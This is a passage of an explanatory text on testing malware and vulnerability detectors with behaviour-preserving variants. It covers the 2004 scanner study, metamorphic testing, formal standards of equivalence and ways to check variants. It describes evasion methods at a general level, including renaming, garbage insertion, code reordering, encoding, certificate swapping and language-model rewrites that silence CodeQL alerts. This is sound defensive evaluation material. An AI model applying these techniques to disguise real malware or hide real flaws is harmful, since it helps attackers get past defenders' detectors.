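# Testing security detectors with behaviour-preserving variants of their inputs

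## Detectors, test sets and the idea of testing with variants

A security detector is a model or tool that labels an input as malicious, vulnerable or harmless. A virus scanner does this for programs and a phishing filter does it for messages. Developers and buyers usually judge a detector by running it on a large collection of labelled examples and counting its mistakes.

In variant testing, the tester takes a labelled input, called the seed, and rewrites it into a variant without changing the behaviour the label is based on. The next section defines what it means for behaviour to stay the same. Variants of a malicious seed are also malicious, so a detector that flags the seed but passes a variant has made a mistake. The tester knows this without analysing the variant separately.

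### How a detector reaches a verdict

The simplest detection method is the signature. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations in Online Malware* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes several forms. One is a cryptographic hash, a short digest of the whole file that changes completely if a single byte changes. Another is a characteristic string of code. Some vendors use fuzzy hashes, computed over chunks of the file, so that a small edit breaks only part of the match. Signatures recognise known malware with little computation and few false alarms.

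Static analysis examines more of the file but still does not run it. *FDM* (2026), a framework for building malware detectors with machine learning, lists the features usually extracted from Windows programs: imported system functions, section headers, text strings and other metadata. Hand-written rules or a trained model then use these features to classify the program. Dynamic analysis runs the program, normally in a sandbox (an isolated environment where it can do no harm), and records which files it accesses, what it sends over the network and how it uses memory.

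A static detector can examine all the code in a file, including parts that rarely run, but it relies on the program's form, which a programmer can change without changing what the program does. A dynamic detector observes behaviour directly, and Meng and colleagues credit this method with fewer false positives, but it covers only what happens during the run. A program that waits for a certain date before acting will look harmless until then. Renaming variables should therefore affect some static detectors but not dynamic ones. But commercial products combine several methods, and an outsider sees only the final verdict.

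### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of mistake

A machine-learning detector usually gives each input a score, which is higher the more likely the model considers the input to be malicious. The detector flags every input whose score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also flags more harmless files.

Christodorescu and Jha (2004), in *Testing Malware Detectors*, the founding study of variant testing, define a detector as a function D that assigns each program the value "malicious" or "benign". For a test set made up of malicious programs M and harmless programs B, the two error rates are:

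- miss rate = (number of programs in M that D labels benign) / (number of programs in M)
- false-positive rate = (number of programs in B that D labels malicious) / (number of programs in B)

Both rates are measured on a particular test set. Nobody can measure a detector's error rate over all possible programs, because there are infinitely many.

Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) built *EMBER2024*, a benchmark of more than 3.2 million files that users first uploaded to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with about 70 antivirus products, between September 2023 and December 2024. They trained a static classifier on files from the first 52 weeks and tested it on files from the last 12. With the threshold set so that 1% of harmless files raise an alarm, the classifier detects 94.48% of the malicious ones. The test set holds 303,000 files of each kind, so the classifier raises roughly 3,000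 false alarms and misses roughly 16,700 malicious files. Many uses of such a detector need a false-positive rate below 0.1%, which requires a higher threshold and would increase the number of misses.

### What a held-out test set leaves open

The 12 weeks of later files are a held-out test set, meaning that the developers kept them out of training so that the detector cannot score well by remembering them. The result is an average over the files that arrived in those weeks. It does not compare a file with a rewritten copy of the same file, as testing with variants requires. Careful benchmark builders even reduce the chance of such pairs. Joyce and colleagues discarded any file that closely resembled one they had already picked from the same week. This sensibly keeps the benchmark from being repetitive, but it also removes many of the inputs that would have shown how the classifier treats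 a slightly altered sample.

A detector can have an excellent average score and still have large weak spots. The same team assembled a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal had detected at first. On the ordinary test set, their classifier scored 0.9971 on a measure that combines precision and recall over all thresholds (1 is perfect). When the challenge files replaced the ordinary malware, it scored 0.5722. Part of the drop occurred because precision depends on the proportion of malware, which was half in the first collection and only about 2% in the second. The rest occurred because the challenge files are harder to detect, but the figures can't be used to determine why, since these files differ from ordinary malware in many ways at once and none is paired with an easier version of the same file.

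A variant supplies the twin. Here is a harmless piece of Python that adds up a list of prices:

```python
total = 0
for price in prices:
    total = total + price
```

And here is a variant, with one variable renamed and the `for` loop turned into a `while` loop:

```python
s = 0
i = 0
while i < len(prices):
    s = s + prices[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The original program and its variant compute the same sum for any list of prices. Suppose a detector is meant to find programs that add up prices, and most such programs in its training data use the name `total`. A model that had learned to look for the name could score as well on held-out data as one that had learned to recognise the addition, because the held-out programs come from the same programmers with the same habits. A variant that renames `total` distinguishes the two models, because only the one that recognises the addition would still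 detect it.

*Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) studies tools that decide whether two pieces of code do the same job. On one benchmark, the model CodeBERT fell from an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 94.06% to 19.89% after a series of behaviour-preserving rewrites. On another benchmark, another model, Mamba, fell from 98.49% to 35.27%. Models with nearly equal scores on the original code scored very differently after the same rewrites, so the benchmark did not rank them correctly. The comparison is unusually clean, and a malware classifier can pick up shortcuts in the same way, although clone detection is not itself a security task.

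Every Android app carries a digital certificate from whoever signed it, and a tester can replace the certificate without changing the app's code. Meng and colleagues did this to some 22,500 apps and submitted them to the commercial antivirus engines on VirusTotal. At the first scan, about a quarter of the "malicious" verdicts disappeared. When the engines scanned the apps again later, the loss had shrunk to 12.8% for apps signed with a widely used public certificate but was still 23.3% for apps signed with a brand-new one. With the public certificate, one engine lost 0.2% of its detections and another lost about 80%. An engine with a loss near the upper figure must have owed much of its success on the original samples to recognizing those exact files.

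### The 2004 study

In the early 2000s, testing laboratories certified scanners on their ability to detect existing malware. The main reference was the WildList, a monthly list of viruses then spreading among ordinary users. A scanner had to detect everything on it and at least 90% of the older or laboratory-only samples that collectors called the "zoo". Virus writers, meanwhile, were disguising old code rather than writing new code. By the summer of 2003, the Sobig worm had gone through versions A to F, each a small modification of the one before. In the slides for their conference talk, Christodorescu and Jha called this certification inadequate because it checked only existing malware at one moment.

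Their alternative was to manufacture the variants. They took eight viruses written in Visual Basic, among them Melissa and Anna Kournikova, and three commercial scanners with up-to-date signature databases: Norton AntiVirus, Sophos Antivirus and McAfee Virus Scan. They first confirmed that all three scanners detected all eight viruses in their original form. Any later miss would then be due to the rewriting. They applied four kinds of transformation:

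- Variable renaming replaces the names in the program with words drawn at random from a dictionary.
- Garbage insertion adds statements that have no effect on what the program does.
- Code reordering moves statements to new places in the file and adds jumps, so that they still run in the original order.
- Encapsulation stores part of the program in encoded form, with a routine that decodes it when the program runs.

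Each transformation has settings, such as where to insert garbage and how much to insert. Christodorescu and Jha varied these at random to sample the possible rewrites, since listing them all would have been impossible for some transformations. They generated between 31 and 5,592 variants per virus and gave the same variants to every scanner. The variants were manageable in size, averaging from 97% of the original for one virus to 223% for the smallest of the eight. Because the test contained only malware, it measured miss rates but not false-positive rates.

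The scanners handled renaming best, and McAfee detected almost every renamed variant. Garbage insertion also caused far fewer misses than reordering and encapsulation, which caused about the same number overall, although Norton handled reordering well. The misses on reordering are more revealing than those on encapsulation because a scanner only has to follow the jumps to recover the order of execution, whereas decoding the encapsulated part, for instance by emulating the program, is hard. Christodorescu and Jha concluded that the scanners wrongly treated the order of statements in the file as the order in which they run.

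Results also swung from one virus to the next. For four of the eight viruses the paper gives exact miss rates, averaged over the transformations:

| Seed | Norton | Sophos | McAfee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Kournikova | 12% | 12% | 75% |
| Melissa | 87% | 100% | 5% |
| Lucky2 | 85% | 100% | 53% |
| Yovp | 56% | 100% | 38% |

McAfee would have ranked last in a test that used only Anna Kournikova, but first by a wide margin in one that used only Melissa. The researchers suspected that each scanner used different techniques for different viruses, some exact and some heuristic, and that its resilience depended on the technique used. They warned readers not to compare the three products directly on these figures, which were not a complete assessment of any of them. The table supports this warning, but the researchers' slides listed comparing scanners among the uses of the method.

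The slides also give a worked example in which Norton missed 512 of 4,432 variants of the Homepage worm, a miss rate of 11.5%. The same slide counts 3,390 variants as detected, which leaves 530 that are neither detected nor missed. If those 530 gave no valid result, excluding them would raise the miss rate to 13.1%. The difference is small here, but every later test has also had to decide how to count variants that give no valid result.

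The paper won a distinguished paper award from the ACM's software engineering group, and researchers soon asked its question about other defences. Rubin, Christodorescu and colleagues (2005) generalised it in *Testing Defensive Systems*: given a known attack and a set of rules for transforming it, how can one test whether a defensive system detects every instance? They applied the rules to network traffic and found five weaknesses in Snort, a widely used tool that searches traffic for known attacks. In some phases of the work, they could generate every variant that the rules allow and show that the tool caught them all, which random sampling cannot do.

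The miss rates of 2004 are history. They describe three old products facing eight small script viruses, and no one should quote them about a scanner on sale today. Even the pattern has shifted. *Fool Me If You Can* (2026) tested six models that judge whether two pieces of compiled code are similar, using 9,565 variants made from 620 programs. Most of the models held up when the testers reordered blocks of code, the change that had defeated scanners in 2004, but recall dropped substantially when the testers altered instructions in place. The question itself has aged less. In October 2026 Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, reported that AI agents searching for a known vulnerability succeeded in 32.8% of attempts on the original code and in 19.1% after rewrites of the sort programmers make every day. (Whether testers ought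 to create new malicious samples at all is a long-running dispute in the antivirus industry, which the section on routine assessment takes up.)

### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers had already met the general problem, which is that testing a program normally requires an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is right, and many programs have no practical one. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed building new test cases from old ones and checking the outputs against each other. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can list all the routes to confirm the answer. But if every link runs in both directions, the shortest route from b to a must be the same length as the shortest route from a to b. The tester runs the program both ways, and if the lengths differ, the program is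 faulty.

A later review by Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), also titled *Metamorphic Testing*, gives the general form. A metamorphic relation is a property that must hold between several inputs x₁, …, xₙ and their correct outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ). The tester picks some source inputs, derives follow-up inputs from them, runs the program on all of them and checks whether its outputs satisfy the relation. The method can find many faults for the effort it takes. Researchers used one simple relation to find more than 100 faults in two popular C compilers.

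Variant testing fits this scheme, although Christodorescu and Jha did not present it that way. (The "metamorphic viruses" in their paper are something else, namely viruses that rewrite their own code as they spread.) The seed is the source input and the variant is the follow-up. If t is a behaviour-preserving transformation, the relation is

D(t(x)) = D(x)

In words, the detector should give the variant the label it gave the seed. Variants are useful because they inherit their labels from the seed as soon as they are made, while labels for other new files are slow to obtain and uncertain. To label the files in EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues waited at least 90 days for antivirus products to catch up, counted a file as malicious only if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and discarded the doubtful cases.

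The 1998 report also shows how little one correct answer proves. Its example is a faulty program for finding a number in a sorted list, which sometimes skips an entry. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, the program correctly finds 25 in sixth place. A tester who tried only that search would miss the fault, but searches for the neighbours, 18 and 40, both fail. Similarly, detecting a seed doesn't show that a detector will also detect its variants.

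A useless detector can satisfy the relation, since one that flags nothing or flags everything always gives the seed and variant the same label. Starting from seeds that the detector already labels correctly, as the 2004 study did, rules out a detector that flags nothing. To expose one that flags everything, the tester must also run harmless programs and report the false-positive rate.

### Newer samples and random noise

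Two other tests also go by the name of robustness, and neither can stand in for a variant test.

One uses newer samples. Malware changes over the years and a detector trained on old files slowly loses its grip, a process known as concept drift. Before 2004 the antivirus tester Andreas Marx had already proposed retrospective testing, in which an old version of a scanner faces malware that appeared after its release. *DRMD* (2025) sets out the conditions for a modern version. All training samples must be older than all test samples, the test samples must come from the same time window, and the share of malware among them must match the real world. The result is often condensed into the area under time, which averages performance over N successive periods:

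AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ [P(k) + P(k+1)] / 2, summed over k = 1, …, N − 1

where P(k) is the detector's performance in period k. *AsmRAG* (2026) reports suitable figures for a standard static model, whose F1 went from 0.948 to 0.936, 0.922 and 0.905 over four periods spanning about a year and a half. That gives an area under time of 0.928.

Testing a detector on programs newer than its training data shows how soon it needs retraining, but not why, because new malware families appear, old ones gain functions and compilers change, all at the same time. A variant test keeps the program's function the same and changes only its form. Both tests can be used together, as in *EXE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of Windows malware detectors that measures accuracy, ageing and resistance to small changes separately. Most of the deep-learning detectors in it matched older methods on accuracy but did worse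 on the other two measures.

The other test adds random noise, either to the bytes of a file or to the numbers a model computes from it. Christodorescu and Jha also used randomness, but only to choose among rewrites that each produced a working program. By contrast, a program with random bytes overwritten will often fail to run, and a randomly altered list of features may not correspond to any program that anyone could write. The two tests can also give opposite impressions of the same detector. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026), an ordinary classifier still detected 99.80% of malware samples after they were automatically rewritten, apparently because the rewriting barely changed the high-level structure that the classifier measures. The paper nonetheless concludes that such rewriting significantly degrades the classifier. That conclusion must rest on its combined tests, in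 which noise also disturbed 20%, 30% or 40% of the groups of features, so the damage there cannot be attributed to the rewriting.

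## What it means for a change to preserve behaviour

Researchers use "behaviour-preserving" in at least four senses, and the same rewrite can satisfy some but not others. The choice of sense matters because a variant keeps its seed's label only if it keeps the behaviour that the label was based on. Otherwise, a detector that classifies the variant differently from the seed may be correct.

### Four standards

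The strictest standard requires identical output on every input. Treat a program p as a function from inputs to outputs and let σ be a transformation, so that σ(p) is the variant. The transformation preserves behaviour if

p(I) = σ(p)(I) for every input I

A consistent renaming of variables normally meets this standard, and so does the loop rewrite in the price example of the previous section.

How strict the equation is depends on what counts as output. Collberg, Thomborson and Low wrote *Breaking Abstractions and Unstructuring Data Structures* for developers who wanted to make their code hard to copy, and they counted only what the user experiences. Their transformed program may run more slowly, create extra files or send messages over the internet, provided the user doesn't notice. It may also behave differently wherever the original crashes or never finishes. Both allowances suit a company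 protecting its code, but they are awkward in a security test, because malware does much of its harm where the user doesn't notice and some vulnerabilities are crashes that an attacker can provoke. A tester who adopts the strict standard therefore has to count files and network traffic as output and include the inputs that crash the seed.

Christodorescu and Jha relaxed the equation in their 2004 study. Their condition is

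∀I ∈ Inputs: p(I) ⊆ σ(p)(I)

Here p(I) is best read as the set of things the program does on input I. The variant must still do all of them and may do more. They gave two reasons for allowing more. New malware often consists of old malware with functions added, so the relaxed condition better matches how malicious code evolves. A virus that infects a program file also carries the host program with it, and the condition lets a tester treat that host as a decoy. *Semantics Aware Malware Detection* likewise notes that malware variants are not equivalent, because their writers add functionality from one to the next. The condition also appears under stricter names. *AsmRAG* calls its requirement "observational equivalence", but its formula requires only that every execution trace of the seed have a counterpart in the variant, so the variant may have others.

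The relaxed condition works for malicious seeds but not for harmless ones. A calculator modified to also delete the user's documents still does everything it did before, so it satisfies the condition, but its label has to change. Testers need harmless seeds to measure false positives, so a suite that relies on the 2004 condition needs a stricter one for those seeds. Even for malicious seeds, the condition has a gap. If the seed deletes a file and the variant deletes it and then restores it from a copy, the variant still performs all the seed's actions but does no lasting harm.

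A third standard asks only for agreement on a finite set of tests. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, define a seed z and a variant z′ as equivalent relative to a test suite Υ. If B(z, τ) is what z does during test τ, the condition is

B(z, τ) = B(z′, τ) for every test τ in Υ

The words "relative to" are essential because a different suite gives a different relation. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* compared the exit status, printed output and written files of original and rewritten programs, and found no difference on 5,282 inputs across 1,165 programs, an average of fewer than five each. It used only inputs on which the original finished normally, so the result is good evidence about ordinary use but provides none about crashes. A comparison can also find differences that the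 rewriting did not cause, because some unmodified malware behaves differently from one run to the next (*Tarallo*, 2025).

The fourth standard requires the variant to keep only the behaviour that determines the label. Cao, Ding and Xu (2026), in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, apply it to flaws in JavaScript packages. Each flaw has a source, where untrusted data enters the program, and a sink, a sensitive operation such as running a system command. A rewrite is valid if data from the same source still reaches the same sink without an effective safety check on the way. It must also keep the function's interface and look like routine maintenance. Using this standard, the researchers tested 172 flaws that the analysis tool CodeQL had reported. For 26.2% of them, at least one of three rewrites by a language model removed the alert while leaving the flaw in place.

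This standard admits variants that the strict one excludes. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020) separates structural edits to Windows programs, which don't change behaviour, from behavioural edits, which change what a program does when it runs but keep its intended function. A behavioural edit fails the strict standard, even though the result is still malware. But to apply the looser standard, somebody has to state which behaviour matters. This is easy for a flaw with a known source and sink, but a malicious program may do a dozen things, and two analysts can disagree about which of them make it malicious. A harmless seed is labelled harmless because it does nothing harmful, so preserving any single behaviour doesn't guarantee that the label still holds, and the strict standard is safer.

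### What undecidability leaves a tester able to claim

No program can take any two programs and always determine correctly whether they give the same output on every input. The proof is short. Suppose somebody had written such an equivalence checker. Take any program `r` that needs no input, throw away whatever it prints, and give the checker these two functions:

```python
def a(n):
    return 1

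def b(n):
    r()
    return 1
```

If `r` eventually finishes, `b` returns 1 for every `n`, as `a` does. If `r` runs forever, `b` never returns. The checker would therefore answer "equivalent" exactly when `r` finishes. That would solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. The same argument applies to the relaxed condition, because `b` does everything `a` does only if `r` finishes. It also applies to the label-fixing behaviour, because that behaviour, if it comes after the call to `r`, happens only if `r` finishes.

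The theorem rules out a method that works for all pairs of programs, but many particular pairs are easy to check. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) studied a common compiler optimisation that deletes "dead stores", instructions that save a value the program never reads again. A checker can verify in polynomial time, which means efficiently even for large programs, that such a deletion leaves the program's results unchanged. Checking whether the same deletion makes the program leak more information can be harder than checking its results, because the leak problem is undecidable in general.

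A tester can prove that a variant preserves behaviour in two ways. The first is to prove a transformation rule correct for all programs that meet stated conditions, then apply it only to those programs. The conditions are usually stricter than necessary, so the tester loses some variants that would have preserved behaviour. The second is to prove that one particular seed and variant are equivalent. Compiler researchers call this translation validation, but their tools make assumptions about how a compiler's output resembles its source. *Semantics Aware Malware Detection* mentions one tool that assumes every branch in the transformed program corresponds to a branch in the original, but a malware writer has no reason to maintain that correspondence.

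Without a proof, the tester has only evidence from running the programs. A single input on which they differ shows that they fail the strict standard, provided they are deterministic, but no number of agreeing inputs proves that they meet it. Agreement does support a statistical claim if the tester draws the inputs at random. After n agreements and no disagreement, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the programs differ on at most a share 1 − 0.05^(1/n) of the inputs in that distribution. This bound is 45% for n = 5 and 1% for n = 300. Even with a 1% bound, the tests may miss a difference in a program that acts only on one date in the year, unless the inputs include that date.

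What the tester can honestly report is therefore either that a rule preserves behaviour for every program satisfying certain conditions, or that seed and variant agreed on certain inputs in certain respects. (The next section covers the procedures for such checks and how often variants fail them. For emails and other text, which nobody can run, sameness of meaning has to replace sameness of output, as the section on language models explains.)

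### The framework of Pierazzi and colleagues

Preserved behaviour does not by itself make a variant realistic. Pierazzi and colleagues were studying attacks on machine-learning detectors, and they proposed that every study of this kind should state four sets of constraints in advance. The same list serves a tester:

- Available transformations are the edits that the tester can make automatically. A tester might allow additions to a program but no deletions.
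- Preserved semantics is the behaviour that must survive, which they define by the test suite Υ.
- Plausibility means that a person inspecting the variant would accept it as an ordinary member of its kind. It usually takes human judgement to check this.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the variant survives whatever cleaning might come before classification, such as a tool that strips out code the program never runs.

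Pierazzi and colleagues used the list to find weaknesses in earlier work. One study of Android malware only added entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. This preserves the app's behaviour, but a defender can find and discard unused permissions before the app is classified. Another study edited apps in ways that may have changed their behaviour, which Pierazzi and colleagues give as a possible reason so many of the edited apps failed. For their own experiments, on 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, they copied working code from harmless apps into malicious ones. They removed nothing, to avoid disturbing the harmful function, so their choice of transformations enforced the 2004 condition.

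Preserving semantics is the only constraint that affects whether the seed's label carries over to the variant. A detector that misses a malicious variant has still missed a malicious program, even if the code looks absurd to a human reader. The other constraints help determine how much the miss matters in practice, depending on the setting. Cao and colleagues require plausible rewrites because a reviewer would probably reject obviously disguised code before it entered a project. Their auditors knew whether each rewrite had silenced the alert when they judged its plausibility, so the study shows that the language model made the kind of edit requested but not that a reviewer would have accepted it. For malware, requiring code to look hand-written would be a mistake, because it would have excluded the encoded variants in the 2004 study, which imitated a disguise that real malware used.

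The formal condition for preprocessing is stricter than its purpose requires. If T(z) is the variant and Λ is the set of cleaning steps, the condition is A(T(z)) = T(z) for every A in Λ, so no cleaning step may change the variant. If one step removes comments, any variant that contains a comment fails, even if the comment came from the seed. A tester can instead check whether the cleaned variant still differs from the cleaned seed. If the two are identical, the transformation tests only whether the detector's owner has installed the cleaning step.

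### Files and feature vectors

A machine-learning detector extracts features from a file and represents them as a list of numbers, the feature vector. Pierazzi and colleagues call the set of real objects the problem space and the set of vectors the feature space. A feature mapping φ assigns each object its vector, so a program z has the vector x = φ(z).

It is easy to compute a feature vector from a program but usually impossible to recover the program from the vector, because many programs can have the same vector and many vectors don't correspond to any program. A researcher who changes numbers in the vector and sees the verdict change has learned something about the model but has not necessarily found a program that the detector misses.

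Suppose a toy detector for Python counts three things: import lines, calls to the function `sqrt`, and function calls of any kind. The seed is

```python
def area(side):
    return side * side
```

and its vector is (0, 0, 0). A researcher working in feature space finds that the verdict changes when the second number rises by 1, which gives (0, 1, 0). No program has that vector, because a call to `sqrt` is itself a function call and the third number must be at least 1. The obvious next attempt is to insert the call and nothing else. This gives (0, 1, 1), but the program now stops with an error, since Python doesn't know the name `sqrt` until the program imports it. A version that works is

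```python
from math import sqrt

def area(side):
    sqrt(4)
    return side * side
```

with the vector (1, 1, 1). The function throws away the result of `sqrt(4)` and returns the same area as before.

The researcher wanted the change δ = (0, 1, 0) and had to accept a further change η = (1, 0, 1). Pierazzi and colleagues call the entries of η side-effect features. A valid transformation T therefore gives

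φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

The side effects follow from the rules of the language or file format and are not chosen to influence the detector, so they may raise or lower its score. If imports make the toy model more likely to flag a program, it may flag the working variant even though it did not flag the impossible vector (0, 1, 0). For real programs, η is usually impossible to calculate in advance, and the same insertion can have different side effects in different programs.

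Executable files are much easier to break than the toy example. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (Kozák, Jureček and colleagues, 2023) describes the Windows format, in which a file is divided into sections and a table near the beginning gives the position and size of each. A model's input may include the number of sections as a single number, which a researcher can simply raise from five to six. In the file, a sixth section needs its own 40-byte entry in the table, its position in memory must be a multiple of a fixed alignment value, and other fields must match the new total size. Kozák and colleagues considered converting vectors back into files too unreliable, so they edited the files directly and compared the programs' behaviour before and after.

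Two theorems in the Pierazzi paper make precise what feature-space tests can still show. A valid transformation can cause a misclassification only if some permitted change to the vector would cause it too. So if a researcher could prove that no permitted change fools the model, no valid variant would fool it either, provided that the permitted changes include everything real programs can produce. The converse needs the extra assumption that for every permitted change, some valid transformation produces exactly that change with no side effects. This is roughly true of photographs, where anyone can alter each pixel independently, but rarely of software, so a misclassification found in feature space still has to be confirmed with a working program.

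### Four hard cases

The standards part company on rewrites that look routine. The table gives the verdict of each standard on four of them.

| Rewrite | Identical output | 2004 condition | Agreement on tests | Label-fixing behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `for` to `while`, leaving a `continue` as it was | fails | fails | passes if no test reaches the `continue` | depends on where the behaviour occurs |
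| Edit to a program that checks its own file | fails | fails | fails once the check runs | fails if the check stops the program first |
| Refactoring that removes the flaw | fails | fails | passes if the tests use only ordinary inputs | fails |
| Change that alters only timing | passes | passes | passes unless the tests measure time | passes unless the label concerns timing |

The loop case comes from *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*. In many languages, `continue` means "skip the rest of this round and go on to the next". Here is a loop that prints the numbers below `n` but leaves out 2:

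```python
for i in range(n):
    if i == 2:
        continue
    print(i)
```

A careless conversion gives

```python
i = 0
while i < n:
    if i == 2:
        continue
    print(i)
    i = i + 1
```

In the `for` loop, Python moves on to the next number after a `continue`. In the `while` loop, the `continue` skips the line that increases `i`, so `i` stays at 2 and the loop never ends. The two versions agree when `n` is 0, 1 or 2, so a tester who tried only those values would accept the rewrite. A correct rule repeats the increase before the `continue`, or leaves alone any loop whose control flow it cannot handle. The broken variant may still be malicious. If a malicious program does its damage before it reaches the loop, the variant does the same damage and then hangs, so a detector that classifies it as harmless has made a mistake.

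Programs that inspect themselves cause a different difficulty. Ahmadvand, Below and colleagues (2019), in *VirtSC*, describe self-checksumming, a protection technique in which a program computes a checksum of its own code and compares it with a value stored at a known position in the file. Any edit to the protected code changes the checksum, and an edit elsewhere may move the stored value. Even a comment can change behaviour in an extreme case:

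```python
print(len(open(__file__).read()))
```

This program prints the number of characters in its own source file, so adding a comment changes its output. The equation for identical output assumes that a program's text is not among its inputs. A tester has to drop such seeds or recompute the stored values after every rewrite. Self-copying malware breaks the same assumption. The Homepage worm of the 2004 study reads its own script file to spread, so a renamed variant produces renamed copies, and its output is not identical to the seed's. The variant is still recognisably the same worm, so a sensible test requires outputs to match apart from the rewriting itself, and the tester should state this.

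The refactoring that removes a flaw is the most dangerous case for a test of vulnerability detectors, because it produces false failures. This function reads a page from a folder:

```python
def read_page(name):
    return open("pages/" + name).read()
```

A visitor who supplies a name beginning with `../` can make it read files outside the folder. Someone tidying the code might write

```python
def read_page(name):
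    return open("pages/" + os.path.basename(name)).read()
```

The library function `basename` keeps only the last part of a path, so the visitor can no longer reach files outside the folder. For any plain file name, such as `help.txt`, the two versions return the same text. The project's own tests would still pass because, as Cao and colleagues note, such tests check a program's functions rather than its flaws. A detector that flags the first version and passes the second is right both times, but a tester who relied on those tests to show that behaviour was preserved would wrongly record a miss on the second. Cao and colleagues therefore count such changes as fixes and exclude them.

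*Beyond True or False* (2026) used small self-contained programs from the Juliet collection because automatic rewriting of large real programs could alter a vulnerability by accident. Two authors marked the lines that cause each flaw, and the rewriting tool left those lines unchanged. This makes an accidental repair much less likely, though a check inserted above the marked lines could still repair the flaw. The test also doesn't measure how well a detector handles changes to the flawed lines themselves.

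A change in timing usually doesn't affect whether a program should be labelled malware. A malicious program that takes twice as long is still malicious, although a sandbox that runs it for a fixed period may record less of its behaviour. In cryptographic code, however, timing can be the flaw. A function that compares a password with the correct one and stops at the first wrong character gives the same answers as one that checks every character, but an attacker who measures its running time can learn how many characters were right. Programmers call code "constant-time" if its running time doesn't depend on the secrets it handles. *FreeSBee* (2026) describes how they sometimes write such code in patterns meant to keep the compiler from optimising that property away. *Formalization of security* (2026) says mainstream compilers are well known to break the constant-time property, for instance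 by introducing branches. It also reports machine-checked proofs that the Jasmin compiler and a slightly modified version of the CompCert compiler preserve it.

D'Silva, Payer and Song (2015) show in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* that the problem extends beyond timing. Several standard optimisations that had been formally proved correct preserve a program's function but violate a security guarantee in its source code. Vu, Cohen and colleagues (2021) give the example of a routine that overwrites an encryption key in memory after use. The program never reads that memory again, so the compiler removes the overwrite as useless and the key stays exposed. A tester who recompiles a seed with different settings to generate variants can therefore make a safe program vulnerable without changing its output. To assess detectors for such flaws, the tester must include time or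 the contents of memory in the behaviour to be preserved.

### Transformations that may break the sample

A tester can also use transformations that are not meant to preserve behaviour, then discard the variants that don't work. Ersan, Malka and Kapron (2017), in *Semantically non-preserving transformations for antivirus evaluation*, took web-based malware and altered its syntax trees, which represent how the parts of a program fit together. The resulting code was always grammatical but did not always work, so an automated system on a cloud of virtual machines filtered out the dysfunctional samples. With two simple transformations, they produced many samples that evaded the four antivirus products they tested.

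Their approach relies on the filter, rather than the transformation, to guarantee that behaviour is preserved. This allows variants that work even though nobody could have proved beforehand that they would, which a rule with cautious conditions never produces. Malware writers can try edits until something runs, so a suite built only from provably safe rules may underestimate what a detector will encounter. If the filter is sound, failing to detect a sample that passes it is a genuine miss.

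A miss on a broken sample is not evidence against the detector, because a program that no longer works is arguably harmless. Counting these misses can greatly inflate the miss rate. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 altered samples, of which 600 no longer work, and the detector misses 450 of the broken ones and 50 of the working ones. The miss rate across all samples is 50%, but the miss rate on working malware is 50 out of 400, or 12.5%. A high detection rate on broken samples is not evidence for the detector either, because it may only be recognising leftover fragments.

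The variants that pass the filter are disproportionately those whose edits happened to touch code the malware could do without, so their miss rate doesn't apply to the transformation as a whole. Passing also shows only that a variant meets the filter's criterion. If the filter checks for one harmful act, it will accept a sample that has lost all the others, which meets the label standard for that act but not the 2004 condition.

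## How to check that a variant still behaves like its seed

No practical check covers every input, so testers combine several. These range in effort from checks that need only the code to checks that need repeated runs or a human reader. Any check can accept a variant that has lost the behaviour behind its label, which adds a mislabelled variant to the suite. It can also reject a sound variant, which shrinks the suite. If most of the rejections fall on one transformation, the suite no longer measures what the tester planned.

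### Conditions tested before a rewrite

A rewriting tool can test, at each place where a rule might apply, whether the rule is safe there. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, built such conditions into 14 transformations for Python projects. One of these swaps the two sides of an addition:

```python
def join(a, b):
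    return a + b
```

If `a` is 2 and `b` is 3, `a + b` and `b + a` both give 5. If `a` is "data" and `b` is "base", `a + b` gives "database" and `b + a` gives "basedata". Python programs rarely state the types of their variables, so the tool tries to infer them. It swaps the two sides only if the order cannot matter for those types.

Programs that inspect themselves, which the previous section discussed, need a condition of their own:

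```python
def count_names():
    x = 1
    y = 2
    return len(locals())
```

The built-in function `locals` lists the variables that exist at that point, so the result is 2. Adding `z = 3` above the `return` would make it 3, even if nothing uses `z`. The tool therefore doesn't add variables to functions that call `locals`. It also doesn't rewrite a `for` loop if the programmer has reused a name that the rewritten loop would need, such as `next`.

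The tool skips any place where it cannot establish that a condition holds. This caution is necessary because a single variant can contain thousands of rewrites. If a rule is unsafe at one place in a thousand and a variant contains 3,000 rewrites, the chance that all of them are safe is about 5%.

The weakness of this method is that nobody examines the variant, so an exception that the rule's author overlooked goes unnoticed. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) applied 39 transformations to C and C++ functions and read the results. Four earlier publications had presented these transformations as preserving behaviour, but 23 of the 39 changed what a function does. Some of the problems came from applying the transformations to new code. For instance, one renaming rule made no allowance for functions that contain assembly code. A rule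 that worked on one collection of programs therefore needs testing again on the next.

Mahmud and colleagues tested their 14 rules by applying each one alone, at every eligible place in three Python projects, and running the projects' own tests. None of the roughly 43,000 tests changed its outcome under any rule. They call this "evidence rather than proof", because it covers only the code that the tests run.

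### Parsing and compiling

One of the faulty rules that Hort and colleagues found moves the declaration of a variable into a loop. Here is a harmless piece of C that uses `i` in two loops:

```c
int i;
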